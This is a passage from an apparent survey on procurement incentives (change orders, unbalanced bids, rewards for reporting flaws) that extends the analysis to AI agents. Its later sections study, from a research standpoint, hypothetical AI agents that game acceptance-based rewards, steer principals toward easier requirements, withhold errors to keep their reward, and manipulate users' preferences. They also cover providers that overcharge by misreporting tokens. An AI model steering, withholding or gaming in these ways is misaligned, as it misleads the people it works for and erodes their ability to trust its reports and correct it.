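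|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 30 | 250 | 140 |
| 400 | 80 | 300 | 220 | 260 |

In the top row, the auction is much better for the buyer even though both bidders hide the improvement. Negotiation is better in the bottom row because the improvement is large and late changes are very expensive, but only if the chosen seller is likely to know of the improvement. If each seller has an independent chance of knowing, that chance must exceed about 71 percent. Negotiation is more attractive if the buyer bargains well or can tell which seller has the most expertise. More bidders make the auction more attractive.

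A scoring auction can reward bidders for good ideas. Bidders propose a design and a price, and the buyer ranks the bids by a published formula. A highway agency could, for instance, credit a bidder for each day it takes off the schedule. In Herweg and Schmidt's model, a scoring auction beats both negotiation and a price-only auction, but the buyer must be able to describe and measure the improvement beforehand, which rules out most flaws the buyer has overlooked.

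The European Union introduced the Competitive Dialogue procedure in 2004 to encourage early discussion of complex projects. Herweg and Schmidt report that many buyers collect suggestions from the bidders, combine them into one design and then hold an auction mainly on price. This approach gives bidders no reason to offer a good idea. Other buyers use the discussions to decide which criteria to score, which is closer to a scoring auction and gives bidders more reason to share their ideas.

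Another reason for public buyers to be wary of negotiation is that it makes favoritism easier. Bajari and colleagues mention a software contract worth $95 million to $126 million that California awarded to Oracle without bidding. Newspaper reports suggested that political contributions and lobbying had influenced the choice.

### Unit prices or a fixed price

A fixed price prevents unbalanced bids because the contractor has no unit prices to skew, and the contractor earns nothing by using more asphalt. But it also makes the contractor bear the risk that the road needs more. Suppose a job is equally likely to take 20,000 or 30,000 tons of asphalt at a cost of $25 a ton. A contractor with a unit price of $25 breaks even in either case. With a fixed price based on 25,000 tons, it gains or loses $125,000, and a contractor that dislikes risk will charge more to take that risk.

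Bolotnyy and Vasserman estimated how much this matters for bridge maintenance in Massachusetts. As in earlier studies, contractors bid high on items that went on to overrun. They also bid lower on items whose quantities were hard to predict, which suggests they were limiting their risk. Bolotnyy and Vasserman used the bids to estimate each firm's costs and dislike of risk, then simulated other kinds of auction. They summarize the results in *The case for scaling auctions when spending on infrastructure*, in Microeconomic Insights.

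| Change from the current unit-price auctions | Effect on state spending, median project |
|---|---|
| Fixed price, with the same firms bidding | +96% |
| Fixed price, with firms free to stay out | +42% |
| Fixed price with later renegotiation, one side having twice the other's bargaining power | +14% |
| Fixed price with later renegotiation, equal bargaining power | +8.5% |

The first two figures differ because a fixed price drives out weaker bidders. The least competitive firm still willing to bid would be 20 percent more cost-efficient and 28 percent less risk-averse than the least competitive bidder under unit prices. Renegotiation helps because it returns some of the risk to the state. These simulations do not include the disruption and disputes that made changes so expensive in California.

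The main simulations assume that contractors cannot influence quantities, which favors unit prices. The state's engineers supervise the work and must approve changes, but the data contain some suspicious cases. In these, winning bidders put very low prices on items, such as signs for diverting traffic, that they then never used. They may have planned from the start to use another listed item instead.

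Bolotnyy and Vasserman therefore tried the opposite extreme, assuming that contractors had deliberately caused every overrun that paid them well. That assumption reduced the disadvantage of a fixed price by only about 30 percent. The result is reassuring for bridge work, where the items are standard and someone inspects and measures them closely. It is weaker evidence about jobs where the buyer cannot tell how much work was necessary. All of these figures come from a model, not from a state that changed its rules.

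Better forecasts might not save the state money either. Removing the uncertainty about quantities would cut spending by 14.5 percent on the median project if bidders' forecasts stayed the same. But if bidders learned the exact quantities, spending would rise by nearly 2 percent, because they would stop making forecasting mistakes that benefit the state.

Hernández-Chanto and Rivera Mora (2024), in *Optimal Scaling Auctions*, argue that buyers should allow skewed bids. In their model, a contractor skews its prices partly to protect itself against risk, even when it knows no more than the buyer, and this protection lets it bid less. The buyer does best by comparing bids using its honest estimates of the quantities, which is already common practice. A fixed price is cheaper only when the costs that vary with quantity are small relative to the contractor's fixed costs. Florida's transportation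 department follows a similar rule, recommending fixed prices for sidewalks and fencing and unit prices for work such as subsoil excavation and the repair of movable bridges.

Their preferred design lets each bidder ask for an upfront payment as well as unit prices. Suppose a contractor spends $90,000 on setting up the site and $24 on each ton of asphalt. With unit prices alone, it must spread the $90,000 over the estimated 25,000 tons and charge $27.60 a ton. It then loses $18,000 if the road takes only 20,000 tons and gains $18,000 if the road takes 30,000. With an upfront payment of $90,000 and a price of $24 a ton, it breaks even at any quantity, so it has no reason to want an overrun.

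The argument for allowing skewed bids assumes that quantities do not depend on who wins. That assumption fits the Forest Service's timber sales poorly, because winning bidders left high-priced trees standing or broke them. A buyer that cannot supervise the work closely still has a reason to cap skewed bids.

### Paying bidders to report flaws

Neither a fixed price nor unit prices give a bidder any reason to point out a flaw before the award. Herweg and Schmidt propose to pay for the information, using an independent arbitrator who knows the industry:

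1. The buyer publishes its design, and bidders send the arbitrator sealed reports of any flaws they have found.
2. The arbitrator checks each flaw and estimates the loss it would cause (Δv), the cost of fixing it now (Δc) and the additional cost of fixing it later (Δx).
3. If only one bidder has reported a flaw, that bidder receives the profit it could have made by keeping quiet. If two have reported it, neither receives anything.
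4. The buyer corrects the design and holds an ordinary auction for it.

If the gain from a late fix is split equally, the reward for reporting the flaw in the earlier example is half of 100 − 20 − 30, or 25. A bidder that reports the flaw receives this whether or not it wins the contract. But if two bidders report it, the arbitrator pays nothing, because competition between them would have removed the profit from staying silent.

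The table shows the buyer's total cost in thousands of dollars, excluding the arbitrator's fee. One seller can build the original design for 1,000.

| Who knows of the flaw | Other seller's cost | Price-only auction | Auction with the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One seller | 1,000 | 1,075 | 1,045 |
| Both sellers | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1,020 |
| Only the more expensive seller | 1,010 | 1,075 | 1,055 |
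| Only the more expensive seller | 1,040 | 1,115 | 1,085 |

In the third row, the reward also stops the more expensive seller from winning by keeping the flaw secret. In the last row, that seller would have lost without the reward, and the flaw would have stayed in the design. Because the seller would have earned nothing by staying silent, the buyer could have paid less than 25, but it cannot know this before it sees the bids.

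So far, the support for this design is a mathematical proof rather than a trial, and the reward is easy to get wrong. A seller that expects to win earns 25 whether it reports or stays silent, so in practice the buyer would want to offer slightly more. The buyer also has to judge its own bargaining power correctly. If it believes it could get four-fifths of the gain from a late fix, it will offer only 10, and a seller that expects to get half will stay silent and wait for its 25.

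The reward is also too small to make bidders search hard for flaws. It depends on what a bidder would earn by staying silent rather than on what the information is worth. If a late fix cost an extra 60 instead of 30, early warning would be more valuable, but the reward would fall from 25 to 10.

Herweg and Schmidt show that sellers will search efficiently if the only seller to report a flaw receives the entire benefit of fixing it early, Δv − Δc, which is 80 here. With equally efficient sellers, the buyer would then pay 1,020 for the corrected project and 80 for the report, a total of 1,100. This equals what the flawed project would have cost the buyer, counting the loss of 100, and is more than the 1,075 it would have paid if the seller had kept quiet and fixed the flaw late. The buyer gains only when both sellers report the flaw.

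Bidders could also collude. If two sellers know of the same two flaws, they earn nothing by reporting honestly, but they can agree to report one flaw each and collect 25 apiece. But to make this deal, they have to tell each other which flaws they have found. A seller that learns of a flaw this way can claim to have known about it already and demand a share for not reporting it.

The arbitrator must be able to recognize a flaw once someone points it out and estimate its costs without bias. Herweg and Schmidt consider this realistic because arbitrators in construction disputes already make such judgments. Estimating the cost of a problem that has not happened yet seems harder than assessing damage to a finished building. A buyer that holds many auctions might manage without an arbitrator, since bidders would stop reporting flaws if it refused to pay even once.

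### When the buyer does not know what to ask

A bidder may know of a risk that may or may not become a flaw. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (Pram and Schipper, 2025) gives the example of digging near a railway station, where the crew might find an unexploded Second World War bomb. Telling the buyer that there may or may not be a bomb gives it no information in the strict sense, because the statement is true of any site. But a buyer that had never thought of bombs can now ask every bidder what a delay would cost.

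Their shorter paper, *Mechanism Design under Unawareness* (2025), gives an example in which two sellers each overlook an item. Seller 1 lists item *a* at 23 and item *b* at 41, a total of 64. Seller 2 lists *b* at 38 and *c* at 29, a total of 67. Seller 1's total is lower, but neither bid covers the whole job.

In Pram and Schipper's design, a mediator combines the lists and sends all three items back to both sellers. Each seller must then price the item it missed, without changing its earlier prices. Seller 1 adds 16 for *c*, which brings its total to 80. If seller 2 adds 20 for *a*, its total is 87. Once neither seller has anything to add, the seller with the lowest total wins, and the buyer pays it the second-lowest total, here 87.

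To encourage sellers to mention everything they know, the buyer pays a bonus to a seller if it was the only one to list every item on the final list. The bonus covers the most the seller could have gained by pretending to know less. In this example, neither seller receives a bonus because neither thought of all three items.

The sellers price each contingency themselves while they are still competing, so the buyer does not need the expert who estimates a common cost in Herweg and Schmidt's design. But it needs a way to ignore irrelevant warnings, or sellers could pad their lists to earn a larger bonus. Pram and Schipper describe a modified version that leaves such warnings out of the calculation. They also assume that a seller knows an item's cost as soon as it learns of the item, but a seller might need a survey to price the risk of a buried bomb. And a buyer that does not know what the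 sellers might reveal can hardly budget for the bonus.

### Approving fewer changes

A simpler approach is to spend less on changes. Texas sharply cut its spending on change orders for road contracts starting in the mid-2000s. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues (2015) estimate that modifications raised bidders' costs by 4 to 6 percent before the new policy and by about 1 percent after it.

If contractors expect fewer paid changes, they have less to gain from hiding flaws, bargaining or recommending additional work. But the Texas estimates are of bidders' costs, not these gains. They also come from a comparison over time, so other developments in the state's construction industry may explain part of the drop.

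The policy prevents some useful changes, so bidders would not believe a promise to refuse every change. But Texas made a weaker commitment, since it reduced its spending on changes without ending it.

Contractors can still bet on quantities when there are fewer change orders, because the buyer pays for the quantities it measures. *Evaluation of Unbalanced Bidding on Highway Projects* (2026), a study of 52 asphalt overlay projects around Fort Worth and Houston, describes unbalanced bidding as a persistent problem.

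### How the designs compare

The table shows how each design affects the four ways to profit. Most entries are inferred from how the design works, because effects have been estimated only for the Texas policy and for the choice between unit and fixed prices. The designs do least to stop contractors from influencing what the buyer decides to change. To limit that influence, the buyer depends more on liability for the result and on second opinions from people with no stake in the work.

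| Design | Forecasting a revision | Hiding the need for one | Bargaining over its price | Influencing what the buyer changes | Main cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost-plus contract | Blocks unbalanced bids | Removes most of the gain | Removes most of the gain | Little effect | Less reason to save, more bills to check |
| Negotiation with one contractor | Depends on the contract type | Helps if waiting would not improve the contractor's terms | Depends on the contract type | Little effect | No competing bids, risk of favoritism |
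| Fixed price | Blocks bets on quantities, but not on changes in scope | No effect | No effect | Removes the gain from larger quantities only | Higher bids to cover risk |
| Unit prices with an upfront payment | Reduces skewing meant to limit risk | No effect | No effect | Can reduce the gain from larger quantities | Supervision of quantities |
| Reward for reporting flaws | No effect | Blocks it for flaws known before the award | Blocks it for the same flaws | No effect | Rewards and an arbitrator |
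| Combined list of cost items | Shares forecasts of new items among bidders | Reduces it | Blocks it for items priced before the award | No effect | A bonus of unknown size |
| Fewer change orders | No effect on quantities | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Reduces the gain | Useful changes that do not happen |

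## Whether the same incentives apply to AI agents

People who delegate long tasks to AI agents, like buyers of custom work, write a specification before they know everything the task will involve. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to specify a project for a human colleague and for an AI. The participants gave the colleague broad goals and the AI long, rigid instructions, because they doubted that the AI could work out what they meant. Even long instructions leave gaps, so people may have to revise them as the work goes on.

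### Two sources of the incentive

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to build a payroll system, and the agent recommends changing the requirements. The recommendation could be self-serving for either of two reasons.

The agent may work for the company but be misaligned, meaning that it has learned to pursue a goal its principal doesn't share. Developers train many agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a numerical reward. If an agent was rewarded when users accepted its work, it may also have learned to talk users into easier requirements.

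Alternatively, the agent may work for a software supplier that has told it to maximize profit, and it may recommend an extra module because the supplier makes money on it. The agent is loyally serving its principal, so the conflict is the ordinary one between buyer and seller. A more obedient agent would make things worse for the buyer.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025), which covers experiments with language models as expert sellers, points out that suppliers can now choose the objective their "expert" pursues. Markets for credence goods often work better than theory predicts, partly because human experts are more honest than pure self-interest would make them. A supplier that writes an AI agent's objective can omit that honesty or require it.

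Many agents fall between the two cases. The buyer gives the instructions, but the provider, the company that sells access to the agent, trained it and chose its default settings.

The argument that AI agents have incentives like a contractor's rests on five premises:

1. The agent or its provider gains from some revisions.
2. The agent notices flaws in the specification that the principal misses.
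3. Replacing the agent halfway through the task is costly.
4. The agent can affect what the principal decides to change.
5. The agent acts on the incentive.

### What the agent or provider gains

Unlike a contractor, an AI agent usually makes no money from a change to the specification. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, raise this objection to their own comparison between AI and human agents. Human agents have their own interests, but a designer sets the AI's goal, so in principle the AI and its designer should share that goal.

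One argument is that an AI system can have a conflict of interest with its designers without planning to deceive anyone, because it follows the reward they specified, which may not match what they wanted. In one boat-racing game, OpenAI rewarded the system for points, and it learned to circle around targets without finishing the race.

The provider's incentive is easier to see. Revisions can raise or lower its profit, depending on how it charges. The table shows this for the payroll system and also includes an agent whose training rewards acceptance.

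| What earns the reward | Revisions that increase it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | More work | Adding a reporting module |
| A flat subscription | Less work | Dropping the reporting module |
| Acceptance of the result | Easier requirements | Loosening the accuracy test |
| A fixed fee per task | A narrower task, with additions billed separately | Making reports a second task |

Providers commonly bill by the token, the piece of text, often part of a word, that a language model produces at each step. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue in *Teaming Up with AI* that per-token billing can encourage wordiness, while subscriptions can encourage providers to lower quality to save on computing. Their example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose performance on complex engineering tasks declined. Its creator attributed the decline to two changes, which let the model decide how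 long to think and set the default effort to a middle level.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret this as higher profit for the provider. That interpretation fits subscribers, who pay the same for less computing, but customers who pay per token would have received smaller bills. The changes were meant to save tokens and reduce delays. The example shows that a provider's settings affect how much work an agent does, but not that the provider changed them for profit.

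*Keep, Customize, or Exit* (2026) models the opposite incentive, which is to provide too much reasoning. A provider sets the price per token and the default amount of reasoning. Each additional token adds the same amount to the bill but improves accuracy by less than the one before. Past some point, more reasoning costs the user more than it is worth, but the provider still earns its margin on it.

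### Billing by the token

A price per token resembles a unit-price contract with a single item, except that the provider both produces the tokens and counts them. The provider also usually sets the price. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) notes that this is the reverse of the usual theory, in which the principal designs the contract.

*Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) shows how a provider that charges by the token could inflate a bill by misreporting the token count. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider could report four ("Da", "ma", "s" and "cus") and charge twice as much for the same word. The user sees only the text and the reported count.

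One safeguard would be to make providers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, since an odd split of a word would then look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that finding the longest plausible split is computationally hard in general, but a dishonest provider can overcharge without finding it. The method they describe splits several tokens, checks whether the model could plausibly have produced the result, and reports the honest token count if it could not.

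They tested the method on answers to 600 prompts, using a small open model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model chose each token from a pool of the most likely candidates. When the pool covered 99 percent of the probability, the method overcharged users by up to 11.2 percent. That figure fell to 1.8 percent when the pool covered 95 percent, and to 0.28 percent at 90 percent. These results come from a setting that makes the output unusually random, which people use for creative writing.

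Competition can strengthen the temptation to overreport tokens. Suppose an honest provider charges $10 per million tokens and a dishonest rival advertises $8 for the same model. By reporting 1,250 tokens for every 1,000 it produces, the rival earns as much per answer as the honest provider, and its lower advertised price attracts more customers.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead. They prove that, among pricing schemes that add up a price for each token, only those based solely on the characters remove the provider's incentive to misreport. "Damascus" then costs the same however the provider splits it into tokens. To keep its average margin, a provider multiplies its price per token by the average number of tokens per character. At a quarter of a token per character, $10 per million tokens becomes $2.50 per million characters. In their tests with the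 Llama model, 92 to 94 percent of answers remained profitable under this rule. The unprofitable ones had few characters per token, as answers in languages other than English often do.

In terms of the garage example, a false token count is overcharging, and the new rule would stop it. But Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could still make the model wordier, which is closer to overtreatment. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested five ways to do this. All five substantially lengthened the billable output while leaving it about as useful.

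These experiments show that providers have a motive and a way to cheat, but not that any provider does. Large providers have a reputation to lose, though Artola Velasco and colleagues point out that many smaller ones have less at stake. The experiments support the premise that providers gain from more work, but they are only indirect evidence about revisions, because padding an answer differs from changing what the principal asks for. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) examines how to check pay-per-token bills.

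### An agent whose reward depends on acceptance

An agent that gains when its work is accepted has the opposite incentive, to make the task easier. Suppose the payroll program must match the old system's results to the cent, and the agent has a 0.4 probability of success. If the results only had to match to the nearest dollar, that probability would be 0.9. The agent's reward is 1 if the principal accepts the work and 0 if not. If the agent urges the principal to relax the requirement, the principal agrees with probability 0.7, and otherwise the original requirement stands.

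Without urging, the agent's expected reward is 0.40. With urging, it is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.75.

Urging a revision therefore benefits the agent as much as raising its chance of success on the original task from 0.4 to 0.75, and it may take far less work.

Suppose that, to the principal, a program that meets the original requirement is worth 100, one that meets only the relaxed requirement is worth V, and a failure is worth nothing. The principal's expected value is 40 if the agent says nothing and 0.63 × V + 12 if it urges the change, so urging the change benefits the principal only if V is more than about 44.

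| Value of the relaxed result | Principal expects without urging | Principal expects with urging | Agent's expected reward with urging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 62.4 | 0.75 |
| 44.4 | 40 | 40 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 40 | 24.6 | 0.75 |

The agent gains the same amount in all three rows because its reward does not depend on V. When V is 80, relaxing the requirement is good advice, and an honest agent with nothing to gain would also recommend it. An agent that recommends it when V is 20 is steering the principal toward a worse result.

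Billing by usage could reverse the advice. If the provider earns a margin of $30 on the original task and $10 on the relaxed one, a 0.7 probability of relaxing the requirement lowers its expected margin by $14. An agent serving the provider's interest would then advise keeping the original requirement, even at a V of 80.

A well-informed principal could avoid the loss by agreeing only when V is above 44. But that threshold depends on the agent's chance of success, which the agent may know better than the principal. If the agent says its chance on the original task is 0.1 instead of 0.4, the principal will accept any relaxed result worth more than about 11.

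### What the agent knows

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give three reasons why an agent may know more than the principal who delegated the task. The agent has read material the principal hasn't, its internal parameters are hard to interpret, and the principal usually doesn't see its reasoning. An agent that has spent hours working on a company's payroll code may know of a conflict between two requirements that nobody at the company has noticed.

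Principals also find it hard to describe what they want. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 people chose between lotteries and then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. The AI predicted 74 percent of their later choices from 13 earlier ones, and 71 percent from their instructions. With just two earlier choices, it predicted as accurately as it did from the instructions. The gap is small, and lotteries are much simpler than payroll systems. Instructions written by an AI did about as well as the choices, so AI can also help principals specify what they want.

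Access to AI could also narrow the principal's disadvantage. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) gave patients a chatbot before outpatient visits and describes how this can reduce their reliance on the doctor's authority. Similarly, a company could have a second agent review the first one's recommendations.

The reviewer would still need to study the same code, and it might miss the same problems. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when the two share blind spots. They also expect the range of work agents can do to grow faster than people's ability to check it. Their argument is theoretical, and a reviewer from another provider may well have different blind spots.

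The premise could also fail because the agent doesn't notice the flaw. The 16 professionals in Petridis and colleagues' study thought of current AI as a literal executor that would "steamroll" through a task, but these were only impressions, and the participants did not run the agents in the study. The agent in the acceptance example also needs less insight, because it only has to judge that one requirement is easier to meet than another.

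### Replacing the agent halfway

Hold-up is harder when the buyer can replace the seller in minutes, and a new agent can start reading the project's files at once. Some of the professionals in the study planned to run several competing agents in parallel, and one described the agents' time as free.

Suppose a replacement agent uses $20 worth of tokens to read the payroll project, and the principal spends half an hour, worth $40, explaining what the files leave out. Switching then costs the principal only $60, so the principal should switch if the current agent's proposal is overpriced by more than that. The price per token is also usually fixed in advance, which leaves little to bargain over when the specification changes.

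Replacing an agent partway through a task is harder if the first agent kept poor records, the deadline is close, or someone has to recheck the finished parts. A company may also have built much of its software around one supplier's tools, though agents can help it move. A new copy of the same agent would have the same training and a provider with the same interests, so avoiding the incentive may require a different provider.

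This is the weakest of the five premises. It matters more for bargaining over price than for steering, because a principal that believes the agent's advice has no reason to look for another agent.

### Influence without authority

The principal decides what to change and can refuse any suggestion the agent makes, but this may not be enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a distinction from Aghion and Tirole's 1997 model between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is the ability to get one's preferred choice in practice. A manager who approves changes after reading only the agent's summary has formal authority but has given up much of the real authority.

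The agent can influence the decision by choosing what goes into the summary. It can also do so earlier, through the design, like the software firm above that made its own reporting module cheap to add and a rival's expensive.

A principal could forbid the agent to comment on the requirements, but would then lose warnings about real flaws. The professionals in the study wanted more of those warnings. Their ideal AI would examine the goals, point out ambiguities and push back on unclear requests. An agent that does this well can influence what the principal asks for, which makes it useful but also means it could steer the requirements.

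### Whether the agent acts on the incentive

An incentive that benefits the provider may have no effect on the agent. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen still consider it reasonable to model agents as maximizing money, partly because agents may take on their providers' goals in training. They concede that AI responds to incentives less predictably than people do and that its response depends on training. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) doubts that incentive design will work well on agents whose decisions nobody can interpret. If so, a bad payment scheme may also do little to make their behavior worse.

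However, an agent can learn to urge users to relax requirements without being paid for it. If doing so led to more accepted work during training, reinforcement learning would strengthen the behavior. An agent trained only on fixed tasks with automated tests had no one to urge, so it never earned a reward for changing a person's mind, though it may have learned other shortcuts that carry over.

The premise requires only that the supplier's agent follow an instruction to maximize profit. The agent might still refuse to mislead customers. The next section covers experiments on whether agents do refuse, and whether they steer without being told to maximize profit.

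### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's paper is an early source for comparing AI training to procurement. A reward function assigns a value to each action in each situation, much as an ideal contract would specify a payment for everything the contractor might do. In practice, reward functions and contracts are incomplete for similar reasons. Designers cannot think of every situation, and describing more of them takes effort. They also do not know how to express some goals in a form a system can learn, and they leave other gaps on purpose, planning to revise the reward when they know more.

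People fill many gaps in their contracts with law and custom. A mover paid per box will still walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such reason to avoid it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to this problem will need AI that can draw on these outside norms.

They also discuss a repair shop that rewards its mechanics for completed repairs. Completed repairs are much easier to measure than honest diagnoses, so the reward encourages mechanics to mislead customers about what their cars need. It may then be better to weaken the reward for the easily measured part of the job. The same reasoning applies to an agent that both recommends requirements and earns a reward for meeting them.

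Their most direct point about revisions is that an advanced system may withhold information to preserve its original reward if it predicts that a person may rewrite it. The original reward determines how much the system stands to lose from a change, much as the first agreement between people sets the terms for bargaining over the next. In the payroll example, an agent working to the relaxed requirement loses 0.5 in expected reward if the principal restores the original requirement, so it has a reason not to report errors of a few cents.

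A contractor usually profits when the specification changes, whereas the robot has an incentive to keep its reward the same. The payroll agent can have an incentive to change its specification and also to keep its reward the same, because the two are separate. It gains from relaxing the requirement only as long as its reward depends on its work being accepted.

The 2018 paper mainly offered an analogy, and its discussion of advanced systems was openly speculative. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) calls it "mostly a conceptual framework" and formulates its own optimization problem. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the comparison to language models, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory of agents that favor measurable tasks. Catalini and colleagues treat alignment as ongoing maintenance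 rather than a specification written once. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) says that researchers are only beginning to address the challenges of autonomous AI agents.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether markets restrain misaligned agents. In this model, a firm gives an agent computing capacity A, and the agent diverts an amount b to a task the owner does not value, such as passing a test without solving the problem. The agent chooses b to maximize

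m × Π(A − b) + f(b),

where Π is the firm's profit, m is the share of profit expected to survive a possible economy-wide loss, and f(b) is the score from the diverted work. It stops diverting capacity when the profit lost equals the score gained.

When many agents divert capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Useful work then becomes more profitable at the margin, which draws the agents back to it. But diversion also makes the economy-wide loss more likely, which lowers m and weakens this effect. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, and their central estimates implied fairly little diversion, but this is weak evidence because the values are guesses. The effect also works only on an agent that cares about the firm's profit. Moreover, Pinter's agent neglects its assigned work instead of trying to change the assignment.

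### Rewards that an agent can influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, provide a formal model of an agent that can change what a person wants. In standard models of reinforcement learning, an action a moves the world from state s to state s′ and earns a fixed reward R(s, a, s′). Carroll and colleagues add θ, which stands for everything that affects the person's judgment, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The reward becomes R_θ(s, a, s′), and the rule for what happens next becomes

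T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a),

so an action can change the person as well as the world. In the payroll example, an unduly gloomy progress report changes θ by making the manager think the original requirement is hopeless.

The main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them, so he rates the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, who rates each later one +100. After three steps the total is +100, and it keeps growing. A system that maximizes the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him, although he would have objected at the start.

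Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of cases with two possible reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the best long-run average reward is higher after the change, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Suppose the payroll agent could persuade a manager to permanently relax requirements in the time it takes to do two tasks. It would give up 0.8 expected acceptances, then gain 0.5 on each later task, so it would come out ahead after two later tasks.

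A shorter planning horizon does not always help. A recommender that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait because its calculation leaves out the later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, which differ in whose judgment counts when a person changes. Some of these notions fail in the case of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would dislike being one.

| Notion of alignment | Whose judgment counts | How it can fail |
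|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please, as with Bob |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so successful manipulation counts as success |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Prevents legitimate changes of mind, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | The person's as it would have developed without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve their judgment, and can still push Derek into poetry |
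| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Allows clickbait and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each of which must find the AI no worse than inaction | Inaction may be the only choice that qualifies |

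These examples prove that each notion can fail, but not how often. The notions in the first three rows already cause problems for the payroll manager. Under the initial reward, the agent would keep pursuing an exact match even after the manager had found good reasons to drop it. Under the final reward, it would succeed by persuading the manager that rounding to the dollar was fine, whether or not it was. The real-time reward has a similar weakness, because it would count the manager's satisfaction even after the agent had misled the manager. Carroll and colleagues liken the final reward to a common way of training language models, in which people compare finished answers.

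The model assumes that the designer knows every version of the person's judgment and how the AI affects it. Even with that knowledge, the designer must decide which kinds of influence are legitimate in order to choose an objective. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory that settles which influence is legitimate. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) builds on their work and argues that influence on preferences is unavoidable and not inherently bad, so the practical task is to govern it.

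## What experiments with AI agents show

No published experiment appears to have directly measured whether an AI agent steers its principal's revision of a specification for its own gain. The closest experiments give agents a reason to exploit a trading partner, change the requirements while an agent is working, or have people make choices with an agent's advice. None of them rewards an agent more for one revision than for another and then lets it advise the principal on which to choose.

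### Bargaining after the money is spent

In *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?*, Yao, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested hold-up in a case where a seller can adapt a machine to one buyer's site for $8,000. Adapting the machine raises its value to that buyer from $10,000 to $22,000, and nobody else wants it. The seller decides whether to adapt it before the buyer offers a price. Once the seller has spent the $8,000, the buyer can offer $1,000. The seller loses $7,000 if it accepts and $8,000 if it refuses, so it accepts. A seller that foresees this does not adapt the machine, even though doing so would add $12,000 of value.

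One remedy is an option, which gives the buyer the right to buy at $15,000. If the option is binding, no sale can happen at any other price. The buyer then buys an adapted machine but not an unadapted one, so adapting earns the seller $7,000. If the option is renegotiable, the buyer can let it lapse and offer $1,000 instead. In theory, the seller is then no better protected than without a contract.

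People invest more than this theory predicts. The table compares pairs of people in an earlier laboratory experiment by Hoppe and Schmitz with pairs of AI agents playing by the same rules.

| Contract | Prediction | Human sellers who adapted | AI sellers that adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 41.5% | 0% |
| Renegotiable option | Never | 67.2% | 0% |
| Binding option | Always | 90.9% | 100% |

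The agents were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, with instructions to maximize their principal's profit. Sellers behaved almost identically without that instruction, and also when the prompt no longer described the deal as a one-off. Across all versions, only two of 5,194 sellers adapted the machine when, in theory, they should not have. One of them, run by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, expected the buyer to pay the full $22,000, but the buyer offered $1,000.

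The agents also responded to the price rather than just repeating a textbook answer. When Yao and colleagues changed the option price so that adapting would lose money, only one of the 185 sellers facing this choice adapted.

In this game the buyer exploits the seller, whereas the usual worry in procurement is that the seller will exploit the buyer. One variant comes closer to that by letting the seller name the price. Without a contract, every seller then adapted the machine and asked for $21,000 to $22,000, nearly all of its value, and every buyer paid. Under the renegotiable option, no seller adapted the machine. The buyer could have claimed an adapted machine for $15,000, leaving the seller with $7,000 after paying for the adaptation, while an unadapted machine sold for about $10,000 with no such expense.

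This is good evidence that current agents bargain hard when their partner has no alternative. But the agents could not exchange messages, make counteroffers or meet again, and any of these might have made the outcome less harsh. The human figures come from a separate study with a different setup. Because both sides had full information, the agents had no flaw to hide or requirement to influence.

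### Breaking a contract instead of revising it

A contractor whose contract has become unprofitable can ask for a change order or break the contract. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents only the second option, because the two sides in their simulation, ContractSim, cannot renegotiate after signing. A caterer supplies meals over 11 weeks that alternate between payment and production. Ingredient prices change, food spoils and deliveries go missing, and only the caterer can see these problems.

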